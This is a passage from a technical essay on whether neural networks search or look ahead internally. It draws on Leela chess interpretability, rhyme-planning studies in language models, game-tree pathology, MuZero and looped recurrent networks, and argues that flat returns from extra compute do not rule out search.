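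That head responds most to one arrangement of squares, in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square. It does so whether this happens at the start of the line or two or four moves later. Because the same mechanism works at several depths, it is less likely that Leela learned a separate trick for each. However, other arrangements depend on other heads, and for some, patching any single head has little effect, so there is no sign of one routine that handles every line in the same way.

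Cruz then looked for comparison between lines. He selected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, each of which Leela chose with a probability of about one half. Patching the first square of either line raised the probability of the other. This alone is weak evidence of comparison, since the probabilities must add up to one and lowering one move's probability raises the other's. But patching the *follow-up* square of one line often had the same effect, which is more informative because it suggests that the later moves in each line affect the weight of its first move. Jenner described a similar unpublished test to Filan, which he had tried on only a few puzzles. When two different first moves led to checkmate, disrupting one left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, but disrupting both lowered it sharply.

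Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer and stronger Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke its activations down into many interpretable features and listed the 100 that most influenced each of the two leading moves in a position. On average, the two lists shared only 7% of their combined features. Suppressing a feature also affected later features for the same move far more than features for the rival move. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. A search that evaluated candidates side by side would produce this separation, but so would a set of pattern detectors with a different detector for each move. The two moves' final scores already depend on different pairs of squares, which encourages separation under either account.

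### Solutions that the last layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined how Leela's choice changes from layer to layer. They switched off everything after a given layer and passed its activations through the network's ordinary output stage, which yields a complete set of move probabilities for every layer. Then they had the layers play each other in a tournament:

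| Last active layer | Elo |
|---|---|
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The full network is by far the strongest player, but in some puzzles an earlier layer ranks the correct move first and the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They applied Jenner and colleagues' filters, but selected forgotten puzzles instead of solved ones, and found 8,648, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and 87% involve a sacrifice. In about two-thirds of them, Leela plays a quiet move instead.

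A failure of look-ahead does not seem to explain the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three kinds of experiment on them and got much the same results as on the solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. The follow-up's square still mattered in the middle layers, the single weight in layer 12 still had an outsized effect, and a probe could read the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% on solved puzzles.

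Sandmann and colleagues then tested whether the late layers override the solution because they favor safe play. They estimated the direction in activation space that makes the network attach more importance to the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations in the opposite direction at layer 13. This recovered 72% of the forgotten puzzles. They also ran Leela's training search on these positions. It put 93% of its visits on the right move on average, so the training target does not explain the network's errors.

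Miłosz and colleagues found a similar pattern in a later Leela network, where the right move ranked second in 71% of the failures. A wrong answer from such a network is therefore weak evidence about what its earlier layers computed. In forgotten puzzles, the network represents the winning line, but a general bias toward safe moves determines which move it plays. This also limits the case that the network is searching, because search has to choose among candidates by their predicted outcomes.

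### Calculation or pattern recognition?

A reader who commented on Jenner's post argued that even "look-ahead" is too strong a term, and that Leela instead recognizes multi-move patterns. It might learn that a knight move to g6 is often strong when the enemy king is on h8, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. It would later learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop can drop back to block the check or a black knight guards h4. A network with such a pattern must also use information about h4, so interfering with that square would damage its choice of move. The reader concluded that the experiments can't distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition even in principle, because the two differ in how the information got into the network.

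Jenner replied that the two lie on a continuum. A network could learn the knight pattern for those exact squares, for those squares and their mirror image, for any pawn that can't safely recapture, and so on up to a very general algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, and cited the attention heads as evidence of mechanisms that many positions share. The critic's test is whether the network can handle combinations that were not in its training games. If the bishop's block had never appeared in those games, a network that played through the moves would still find it, but one that relied on a learned pattern would miss it.

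The critic later tested Leela on composed chess problems, which differ from ordinary games and are hard to guess. After filtering, 1,895 problems had exactly one winning move, and Leela chose it in slightly more than half of them. It solved deeper mates more often than shallower ones, though one would expect the opposite if it had calculated them. Its estimate of White's winning chances stayed at about 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their depth, and about 30% for those it missed, although a player who had seen a forced mate would be close to certain of winning.

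The depth result is the weaker half of this evidence. The critic's explanation is that short problems tend to begin with more surprising moves, so depth was not the only thing that varied. The winning estimates are harder to dismiss. Jenner answered that the problems are so difficult that Leela often finds the first move without detecting why it works, which is why he used puzzles that a weaker network fails. He also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The critic conceded that the results were compatible with a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally contributes.

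Later work provides evidence both for and against look-ahead. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which the newer Leela network gave a move that delivers checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Any program that tried each legal move and checked for mate would have found it. When they removed one of White's own pawns that had nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. This sensitivity to an irrelevant pawn looks more like competing patterns than calculation. But the probability fell to 9.3% when they copied a signal for "an enemy rook defends this square" onto the mating square, so the network does take into account whether the opponent could answer the move.

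There is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in sharp tactical positions, if look-ahead means representing a future move and using it to choose the present one. The evidence doesn't show that the network finds that future move by playing through the moves in between, which is what the critic means by look-ahead. Cruz likewise says that he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The evidence for search is suggestive at best, since nobody has shown that the network generally chooses among several lines by evaluating their outcomes. All of this evidence comes from a narrow selection of puzzles, and Jenner reports that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions.

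### No inside setting to raise

More computing time could not have settled this dispute, because Leela's network has a fixed depth and so shows no returns from added internal compute, whichever side is right.

The engine around the network does have a setting, the number of nodes (roughly, positions) that its tree search examines, but this is an outside setting, so the first premise of the argument from flat returns fails for anything inside the network. Sandmann and colleagues measured how often the full engine finds the right first move at different budgets:

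| Nodes | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 99.98% |
| 32 | 78.3% | over 99.99% |
| 128 | 92.0% | over 99.99% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 100.0% |

The same engine and network produce a steep curve on one set of puzzles and a flat curve on the other, and signs of look-ahead appear inside the network on both. The curves differ because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the network's first choice was already right. The puzzles it had already solved left no room for improvement, as with those on which Stockfish scored almost 100%.

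The tournament between layers is the closest equivalent to a time curve for the network itself. The rating rises by only 124 points from layer 5 to layer 11, then by 1,151 over the last three layers. The follow-up move's square has its large effect on the final choice around layers 10 and 11, before most of that gain. The output stage was trained to read only the last layer, so the ratings may understate what the middle layers contain. A tester who compared the network's play at layers 5 and 10 would see little benefit from the five extra layers, even though by layer 10 the network holds information that the final choice depends on.

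### Planning a rhyme

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that chess may favor look-ahead unusually strongly, which leaves open whether language models do anything similar. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the end of the second line has to rhyme with the end of the first. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes *improvisation*, in which a model picks a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, from *planning*, in which it picks the rhyme in advance and that choice shapes the words before it.

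The best-known evidence for planning comes from a 2025 Anthropic study by Lindsey and colleagues. They gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it" and found that features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were active before it wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line, so those features had a causal role, as the squares of future moves do in Leela. Representing two candidate endings is closer to search than representing a single line of play, but it doesn't show that the model compared where each would lead.

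Results for other models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that artificially activating a different rhyme changed the ending in the larger Qwen-3 models it tested (8 to 14 billion parameters). The words before the rhyme also changed but did little to prepare for the new rhyme. Given those words without the artificial activation, the models often went back to the original rhyme.

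Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between reading information from a model's activations and showing that the model uses it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models and could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in all of them. But when they patched those activations, only Gemma-3-27B depended on them. The others relied on the rhyme word in the first line throughout, so probing alone would have suggested a plan that they did not use. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) also found that smaller open models choose the rhyme only when they write it. The paper estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than these models, and its tools might miss some forms of planning, so it describes Anthropic's result as "not recovered" in them rather than refuted.

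## Searches that gain nothing from more compute

A tic-tac-toe program can examine the entire game, because only 255,168 sequences of moves lead from the empty board to a finished game, and an ordinary computer can go through them in seconds. The program labels every finished game as a win, a draw or a loss, then works backwards, assuming that each player always picks their best move. This procedure, *minimax*, shows that perfect play leads to a draw. The program compares every possible line of play, so it searches by any reasonable definition. Yet allowing it a thousand times as long per move would not improve its play, because it has no lines left to examine.

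A search has reached *saturation* when further steps no longer improve its answer on the problems tested. The argument from flat returns holds only if the search can still improve its answer, which the tic-tac-toe program's search cannot. Few programs exhaust their problem as that one does, but a search can saturate long before that point. Its candidates may all lead to the same outcome, its evaluation may be wrong in a way that searching further does not correct, or a learned policy may already propose the move that the search would pick. Researchers have found signs of all three in programs with an explicit search.

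### Candidates with the same outcome

All nine opening moves in tic-tac-toe lead to a draw under perfect play, so a program facing a perfect opponent gains nothing by comparing them. A search can help only when the candidates it compares lead to different outcomes.

Suppose that the candidates differ in a share d of situations. In those situations, a random choice succeeds with probability r and the search's choice succeeds with probability q. Elsewhere the choice makes no difference, so

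gain over a random choice = d × (q − r) ≤ d × (1 − r)

Take a robot in 100 situations. In 60 of them every action it might propose succeeds, and in 22 every action fails. In the other 18, each proposal succeeds with probability one half. A robot that makes one proposal and acts on it succeeds in 60 + 9 = 69 situations on average. Now let it make several proposals, with a perfect judge that always finds a successful one if there is one:

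| Proposals per situation | Expected successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 73.5 |
| 4 | 76.9 |
| 8 | 77.9 |
| 16 | 78.0 |

Even the perfect judge adds at most nine points, and going from 8 proposals to 16 adds less than a tenth of a point. A judge that picks a successful action in 60% of the 18 situations adds only 1.8 points to the original 69, and one that does so in 40% of them lowers it by 1.8 points.

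Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, measured these quantities for Cosmos Policy, a robot controller built from a video-generation model. The controller proposes actions, predicts what the cameras will see next and estimates the value of the result. The tasks, which included opening a door and turning on a stove, came from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. In each of 263 situations, the controller proposed eight candidates, each a short sequence of movements. Liu and colleagues ran every candidate twice from the same saved situation, executing its first 16 steps and then letting a fixed version of the controller finish the task.

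Choosing among the eight by the controller's own value estimates gave a success rate 1.66 percentage points lower than choosing at random. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, from resampling whole episodes, was −2.49 to −0.71. Much of the loss came from the task of turning on the stove, but the estimated difference stayed negative without that task.

They built a *hindsight oracle* to find out how much a better judge could have gained. The oracle picks a candidate using information about how the candidates turned out, which no deployed robot could have, yet it gained only 1.40 points over a random choice (interval −0.25 to 3.40). Resampling individual situations instead of episodes gives an interval just above zero, but situations within an episode are not independent.

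The oracle had so little to gain because in 215 of the 263 situations (82%) all eight candidates had the same outcome in both runs. In the door task this was true of all 37 situations. The candidates still moved differently from one another, and their movements varied at least as much in these situations as in the rest.

Even the other 48 situations overstate the room for improvement. One candidate succeeded twice while another failed twice in only 20 of them, and chance alone would produce about 15 such cases. With two runs per candidate, Liu and colleagues can't tell how much a good judge could reliably gain, and they limit their conclusions to this controller and simulator.

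Candidates can also look alike because the good ones are too rare to turn up. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chain of states in which one action moves an agent forward and every other action traps it for good. The only reward is at the end. A program samples m random sequences of n actions, simulates them with a perfect model and picks the best. With A actions to choose from at each step, it finds a sequence of any value with probability

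1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With ten actions, three-step sequences and 1,000 samples, the chance of finding the successful sequence is about 63%. With ten-step sequences it is one in ten million, because nearly every sample ends in the trap and scores zero. A thousand times as many samples would raise it only to one in ten thousand. A tester would see a flat line near zero over that range, even though the program compares a million plans at the upper end. Chang and colleagues point out that the agent could have avoided the problem by following the value function without searching, because the value function correctly ranks the forward action first at every step.

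### Game trees in which deeper search hurts

A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth, estimates how good the positions there are and applies minimax to the estimates as if they were true. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that searching deeper in this way makes decisions more random on infinitely many game trees. Beal independently discovered the effect, now called *game-tree pathology*. Until about 1980, almost everyone who worked on such programs had believed that deeper search improves decisions. According to *Pathology in Single Agent Search*, Nau and Beal had both wanted to explain why minimax reduces the errors in the estimates, but found that it amplified them in their models.

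In Nau's trees, every position where the choice matters has m correct moves and n wrong ones. As the search gets deeper, the probability of choosing a correct move approaches m/(m + n), the same as guessing at random. The theorem assumes that errors at different positions are independent, and it holds for almost every evaluation function and all but finitely many values of m and n. It applies only when the search stops before the end of the game.

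Decisions become random because all the moves end up with the same score. Suppose each position offers two moves, and the evaluation function gives any position, good or bad, the highest possible score with probability x. When the player chooses, a position gets the highest score if either move leads to a position with that score, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)². One level further up, the opponent chooses, and a position gets the highest score only if both moves lead to positions with that score, which squares the probability. Starting from x = 0.5, the probability is 0.56 after two levels, 0.65 after four, 0.77 after six, 0.90 after eight and 0.98 after ten. By then a winning move and a losing move almost always have the same score, so the program has to pick between them at random.

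This happens whenever x starts above about 0.382. The threshold falls towards zero as the number of moves per position grows, so Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, expected games with many moves to be more vulnerable. He tested this on two artificial games. In a P-game, invented by Judea Pearl, each square of a board is randomly a win for one side or the other. The players take turns dividing the board into equal strips and discarding all but one, until a single square decides the game. Positions at the same depth are independent. An N-game has the same moves, but who wins each square depends on small advantages that add up along the path to it, so positions with a shared history have similar strength.

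The program evaluated a position by the share of its squares that favored the player. Nau measured how often it preferred a winning move to a losing one, where guessing would be right half the time. These are his results for games that last seven moves and offer five choices per move, based on 3,200 games of each kind:

| Search depth | Correct in P-games | Correct in N-games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
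| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

In P-games, decisions get slowly worse as search deepens, until the search comes within one move of the end of the game, where its estimates are exact and every decision is right. A tester who compared only depths 2 and 4 would find a difference of about one percentage point, small enough to be due to chance, and would report flat returns. With two choices per move instead of five, the same kind of game isn't pathological, and accuracy rises from 77% at depth 2 to 81% at depth 5.

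Chess programs, however, did improve with depth. Results from the N-games suggest that deeper search helps when neighboring positions have similar strength, as they usually do in chess. Nau also reports two results of Pearl's. For a certain class of games, search avoids pathology only if the evaluation error falls by more than half with each extra level. But the pathology disappears if some lines of play end early, at random points in the tree, and chess has many such quick endings.

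Searching deeper can make play worse, an effect called lookahead pathology. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010, as summarized in Nguyen and Ramanujan's 2022 *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*) concludes that the effect is worst in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighboring positions and an evaluation function that returns only a few distinct values. It also concludes that pathology is not widespread in real games, though it occurs in some sub-games of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. Zuckerman and colleagues (2018) go further and argue that every game that both players could win should have some sections where a shallower search plays better.

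Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether Monte Carlo tree search, the method in AlphaZero, can behave in the same way. They studied artificial games in which a single wrong move can lose. They proved that if every wrong move loses, the search can get worse with more simulations even when it evaluates each position perfectly. This happens because the search averages over the positions it visits. Deep in these trees, the share of winning positions is nearly the same after a good move as after a bad one, so the averages for the two moves converge.

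The proof requires the constant that controls exploration to be at least √(N³ / (2 log N)) for N simulations. For 100 simulations that is about 330, hundreds of times larger than the values in common use. With a constant this large, the search spreads its visits almost evenly and makes little use of earlier simulations' results. The theorem therefore has little bearing on ordinary settings, but the paper also reports pathology in experiments on a range of these games.

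### Overestimated values

The theory of pathology treats evaluation errors as random, but a search can make even random errors worse by selecting for them. Suppose every candidate plan is worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten estimates is then about 1.5 on average, the highest of 100 is about 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2. Adding candidates raises the estimated value of the chosen plan but not its real value.

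Chang and colleagues found a related problem in MR.Q, a program that learns to control simulated bodies. MR.Q learns to predict the consequences of its actions only to improve its internal representations, and its policy chooses actions without search. A similar program, TD-MPC2, searches by simulating many action sequences three steps ahead, adding a learned estimate of the value of what follows, and refining the best sequences. It then selects one and executes its first action. Chang and colleagues gave MR.Q the same search procedure.

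On 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control problems, search improved TD-MPC2's performance on 11 and worsened MR.Q's on all 12. Prediction accuracy does not explain the difference. On a task where a humanoid figure has to stand up, MR.Q's estimates of a plan's value were off by about 4 points and TD-MPC2's by about 41, yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

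Chang and colleagues trace the harm to the way MR.Q learns values. Its value function learns from data that the search collected, but its training targets assume that the policy will choose the next action. The policy and the search often prefer different actions, so the program has to estimate values for actions missing from its data, and these estimates tend to be too high. As a remedy, they trained ten value functions and always used the lowest of the ten estimates. With this change and a few adjustments to the training settings, the same search procedure gave very different results:

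| Benchmark (normalized score) | No search | Search added | Search with lowest of ten estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

On HumanoidBench without hands, adding search made no clear difference, since the confidence intervals for the two scores, 0.48 and 0.46, overlap. The program was searching, though someone who saw only those scores might conclude otherwise, and its score rose to 0.59 once the evaluation improved. On the Control Suite, even the corrected search did slightly worse than no search. All these scores come from separately trained agents, so the differences between them include the effect of search on what each agent learned.

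A poor selection method can also hide a search's progress. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, had language models plan disaster-response tasks by combining 26 software tools. The models wrote up to 34 plans per task, and the program returned the most frequent one. A vote doesn't predict outcomes, so this is search only in a loose sense, but generation and selection are easy to measure separately. In one configuration with GPT-4o-mini, the returned plan was correct on 131 of 183 tasks after eight attempts and on the same number after all 32. Over that range, the number of tasks with at least one correct plan rose from 143 to 153. The extra compute was producing new solutions, but the vote discarded them. Replacing the vote with a model that checked plans against the tools' specifications didn't help, since it fixed 90 wrong choices but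 overturned 175 right ones.

### MuZero with and without search

A search with a good evaluation function can still add nothing if it starts from a good enough policy. For example, if AlphaZero's policy ever exactly matched the search that trains it, running the search would change no moves. Similarly, recurrent Sokoban agents gain less from extra thinking steps as training progresses.

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, runs a similar tree search but simulates moves with a learned model instead of the rules of the game. It normally uses search to compute the targets its policy learns to match, to choose the actions that produce its training data, and to choose actions at test time. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, switched these uses on separately across eight tasks. On their scale, an untrained policy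 scores 0 and the full program scores 100.

A minimal version, which looked only one step ahead to compute its targets and acted from its policy, reached a median of 46.7. The "Learn" variant added deep search to compute the targets, and "Data" added it to choose actions during training. "Learn+Data" did both, so it trained exactly as the full program did but used no search at test time. Hamrick and colleagues also gave the full program up to 625 simulations per move at test time. It had trained with 10 in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban and 50 in the other tasks included in this test.

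| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data | Effect of more simulations at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 | better |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 | no clear effect |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 | no clear effect |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 | no clear effect |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 | no clear effect |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 | worse |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 | slightly better |
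| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 | not tested |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 | |

The median of 90.3 for "Learn+Data" means that the policy kept most of the benefit of search after the search was switched off. In six of the eight tasks, searching at test time added at most about 12 points. The exceptions were Acrobot, which requires swinging up and balancing a double pendulum, and Go, where search raised the win rate against a strong amateur program from 40% to 72%. Hamrick and colleagues did not try larger budgets in Go, but they cite the original MuZero work, which found that more simulations helped there.

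The larger budgets helped in only two of the seven tasks tested. Sokoban had little room to improve, since MuZero already solved about 96% of the levels. Across the seven tasks, the median score with 625 simulations was 4.7 points lower than with the normal budget. MuZero ran the same search algorithm in Cheetah, Humanoid, Hero, Ms. Pacman and Acrobot, but testers applying the argument from flat returns would have concluded from Acrobot that it searches and from the other four that it does not.

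These flat results have at least two possible explanations. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) mentions that the policy may already be optimal, which would leave the search nothing to find. But the paper's experiments support another explanation, that the search can't identify better moves because the learned model evaluates them inaccurately. In three simple environments, the model's errors were larger for action sequences that MuZero was less likely to take. The policy keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is accurate, but the policy already favors those actions. Without this guidance, search with the learned model failed completely in two of the three environments.

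Giving the program a perfect model helps separate the two explanations. If the policy were already optimal, a perfect model would make no difference. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the actual simulator, and more simulations then improved results in every task but Hero. In Ms. Pacman the score more than doubled, which suggests the policy was far from optimal and errors in the learned model had kept the curve flat. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the simulator also gives the search hidden information, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. In most other tasks the gain was small, with a median of about two points.

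But a perfect model doesn't correct the value function. Hamrick and colleagues also tried a breadth-first search that ignored the policy and chose the action with the highest estimated value. In Sokoban, where each position offers five actions, five simulations are enough to evaluate them all once. This search did much worse than following the policy with no search, even with the simulator as the model. The value function was probably least reliable for actions that the policy rarely takes, and the breadth-first search evaluated those actions as often as any others.

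### A rendering fault that grew with compute

A search can also improve a system's decisions while the measured score stays flat, if the extra computation disturbs the test. Liu and colleagues found such a fault in the software that runs RoboCasa. When the simulated kitchen resets, the software creates a new simulation before deleting the old one. If the deletion happens at the wrong moment, it destroys the graphics memory that the new simulation draws into. The robot's controller then receives frozen or scrambled camera images, and no error message appears.

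When the controller acted on its first proposal, the fault affected 8 of 1,200 episodes, or 0.67%. In a planning mode that made separate calls to predict future states and estimate their values, it affected up to 65%. Liu and colleagues describe a steady rise with the computation spent per decision, but the evidence for a rise comes almost entirely from the planning mode. Their intermediate setting, which sampled eight candidates without the separate calls, had no affected episodes out of 40. This result is uninformative, because even a rate of 0.67% would produce an average of only 0.27 affected episodes in a sample of that size. The planning mode was a nonstandard configuration, and no published benchmark result depends on it.

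The corrupted images do cause failures. Liu and colleagues ran 200 episodes with and without the fault, and repairing it raised successes from 102 to 105. All three additional successes were in episodes the fault had corrupted.

A fault like this could cancel a real gain. Suppose that planning raises a robot's success rate from 60% to 70% when the images are correct, but also corrupts the images in 20% of episodes, where the robot succeeds only 20% of the time. The measured rate with planning is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, the same as without it. Liu and colleagues compared the eight candidates only on data with verified images, so the fault doesn't explain why the value estimates performed poorly there. To detect the fault, they fill the image memory with a marker before each frame and check afterwards whether the software has drawn over the marker.

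## Networks not trained to use extra steps

A tester can run a recurrent network for more steps than it ran in training without changing its weights or adding an external program. The extra steps extend the network's own computation. Whether they improve the answer depends on the process the network learned in training, which may work for ten steps but fail at eleven.

The nine-node graph search can fail in this way. Suppose that each round keeps only the newest frontier and discards the nodes from earlier rounds:

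x(r + 1) = M·x(r)

After four rounds the list has a 1 only at T, so an output stage that reads the list at that point finds the target. After five rounds it has a 1 only at G, and after six it has no 1s. With one such list for each first move, the network still compares the routes through A and B. If every target in training was four edges away and the network always ran for four rounds, it would make no mistakes, but with a fifth round it would miss the target.

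Extra rounds can also push the state outside the range covered in training. Suppose the network retains every node but does not cap each entry at 1, so that x(r + 1) = x(r) + M·x(r). The largest entry is 20 after six rounds and 15,504 after 20. Training that always stopped at six rounds would fit the output stage only to entries up to 20 and would not constrain its output for larger ones.

Both networks search, but each suits one budget, much as a contract algorithm does.

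### Overthinking

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) showed in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* that networks trained with a fixed number of steps can sometimes use extra ones. They trained recurrent networks on 9×9 mazes, with 20 passes through the same four layers, and tested them on 13×13 mazes. The networks solved about half of the larger mazes with 20 passes and more than 70% with 25. They also trained networks to compute prefix sums, which means reading a string of bits and reporting, for each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings with the number of passes used in training, and over 90% with more.

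Neither gain requires search. Each bit of a prefix sum follows from the bits before it, so there are no alternatives to compare. In an example that Schwarzschild and colleagues plotted, the network settled the early bits first and the late bits last, as a simple loop would. The mazes came from a depth-first generator, which normally leaves exactly one route between any two points, so a solver can block off dead ends one square at a time until only the route remains.

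Schwarzschild and colleagues took each answer from the pass at which the network was most confident, which can hide damage from later passes. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) found in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* that such networks often deteriorate when they run far beyond their training range, a problem they call *overthinking*. On 13×13 mazes and 48-bit strings, some networks first improved with extra passes, then collapsed.

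They made two changes to prevent this. The first, *recall*, gives the network a fresh copy of the problem at every pass, so that it no longer has to carry the problem in its own state, where errors accumulate. The same change repairs the frontier search above. Let s be a list with a 1 for the starting node and 0 elsewhere, and add it back in every round:

x(r + 1) = min(1, s + M·x(r))

The search now begins at the start again in each round, so once T has a 1, it keeps it however long the network runs. The search still compares the same routes.

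Bansal and colleagues also changed the training procedure. They ran the network for a random number of passes, treated the result as a new starting point, and trained the network to reach the solution after a further random number of passes. The network then can't rely on a behavior that occurs only on, say, the fifth pass, because the number of passes before the new starting point varies.

With both changes, networks trained on 9×9 mazes with at most 30 passes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes. With recall alone they solved 83%, and without recall they failed. The best networks solved 801×801 mazes using 20,000 passes. Rewarding speed hurt performance on large mazes in a preliminary experiment, where Bansal and colleagues weighted later passes more heavily in the loss, which penalizes long running times. Those networks solved 94% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 ones.

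The same training choices determined the shape of the curve in chess. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 600,000 easy puzzles, again with at most 30 passes, and tested them on harder ones. Accuracy held steady with both changes but fell substantially after about 70 passes when they left out either one. A tester who started at 70 passes would see flat returns from the network with both changes and falling returns from the others, and could not tell from either curve whether any of them compared candidate moves.

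### Path independence

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, proposed a more general account of which networks can run for longer. They call a network *path independent* if, for a given input, it settles into the same final behavior whatever state it starts from. They illustrate the idea with two simple rules:

x(t + 1) = x(t) + 1

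x(t + 1) = (x(t) + 1) / 2

The rule that adds 1 never settles, and its value depends on where it started and how long it has run. The averaging rule approaches 1 from any starting point. From 9, for example, it goes to 5, 3, 2 and 1.5. More steps therefore bring it closer to its answer, and an error partway through does no lasting harm. Anil and colleagues compare path-dependent systems to a weather simulation, where running on into Wednesday doesn't improve the forecast for Tuesday.

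The test for path independence lets a network settle on two different inputs, swaps the two final states, and runs the network again on the original inputs from the swapped states. A score of 1 means the network returned to the same final states. On 13×13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze, while one with a score of 0.32 solved 87%. With starting states chosen to mislead the networks, accuracy stayed at 100% in the path-independent network and fell to zero in the other.

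The correlation could have another cause, so Anil and colleagues also changed the training. They retrained 12 prefix-sum networks, starting half of the examples from random noise or varying the number of steps at random. Both methods made the networks more path independent and more accurate on longer strings. Penalizing path independence made them less accurate. Some five-layer networks trained from mixed starting states performed poorly at their training depth but perfectly after many more steps.

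Path-dependent networks, by contrast, got worse beyond their training depth, even on problems like those in training. But path independence concerns stability rather than search. Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function is path independent, even though it adjusts a single candidate without comparing it to others. The frontier search without recall does compare routes, yet it is path dependent.

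### Looped language models

Several recent language models loop in the same way, passing their activations through one group of layers many times before they produce each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers read the input, four layers form the loop, and two more produce the output, so 32 loops give it an effective depth of 132 layers. They started the loop from random noise and drew the number of loops at random, with an average of about 32. Training minimized

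E_x E_r [ L(m(x, r), x′) ]

where m(x, r) is the model's prediction for text x after r loops, x′ is the same text shifted by one token, and L measures the error. The average runs over many values of r, so the model has to predict well after different numbers of loops. In training with a fixed number, r is a constant and the loss places no demand on any other value.

The model improved with more loops at test time. Its performance leveled off sooner on simple science questions than on mathematical word problems, as one would expect if easy problems need fewer steps. Geiping and colleagues also tried giving the looped layers the current step number as an input. These models could not run beyond their training range, which fits Bansal and colleagues' explanation for overthinking.

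The Ouro models, which *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced, trained with at most four loops. The paper reports their scores with up to eight. These are results for the versions with 2.6 billion parameters:

| Loops | Olympiad problems (reasoning version) | MMLU, academic knowledge (base version) | HellaSwag, choosing a plausible ending (base version) |
|---|---|---|---|
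| 1 | 19.0% | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 68.6% | 67.6% | 77.6% |
| 3 | 75.6% | 73.6% | 79.1% |
| 4 | 76.4% | 74.6% | 79.6% |
| 5 | 71.9% | 74.4% | 79.6% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 73.8% | 79.6% |
| 7 | 57.6% | 72.9% | 79.6% |
| 8 | 39.3% | 72.2% | 79.5% |

Doubling the loops from four to eight halves the reasoning version's score on Olympiad problems. The same change lowers the base version's MMLU score by about two points and doesn't affect its HellaSwag score. Someone who didn't know that the model was trained with at most four loops might mistake the HellaSwag result for evidence about its method.

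Ouro and the model from Geiping and colleagues differ in many ways besides the number of training loops. *Parcae* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison between two ways of randomly choosing that number. Both aim for an average of eight, but one truncates the distribution and so covers a narrower range. The resulting models predicted unseen text almost equally well with eight loops, but the one trained on the narrower range did worse with 4, 16 or 64. A test at eight loops alone would therefore have missed the difference in their ability to use extra steps. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), in its overview of this research, also reports that random stopping during training improves performance at depths a model was not trained on.

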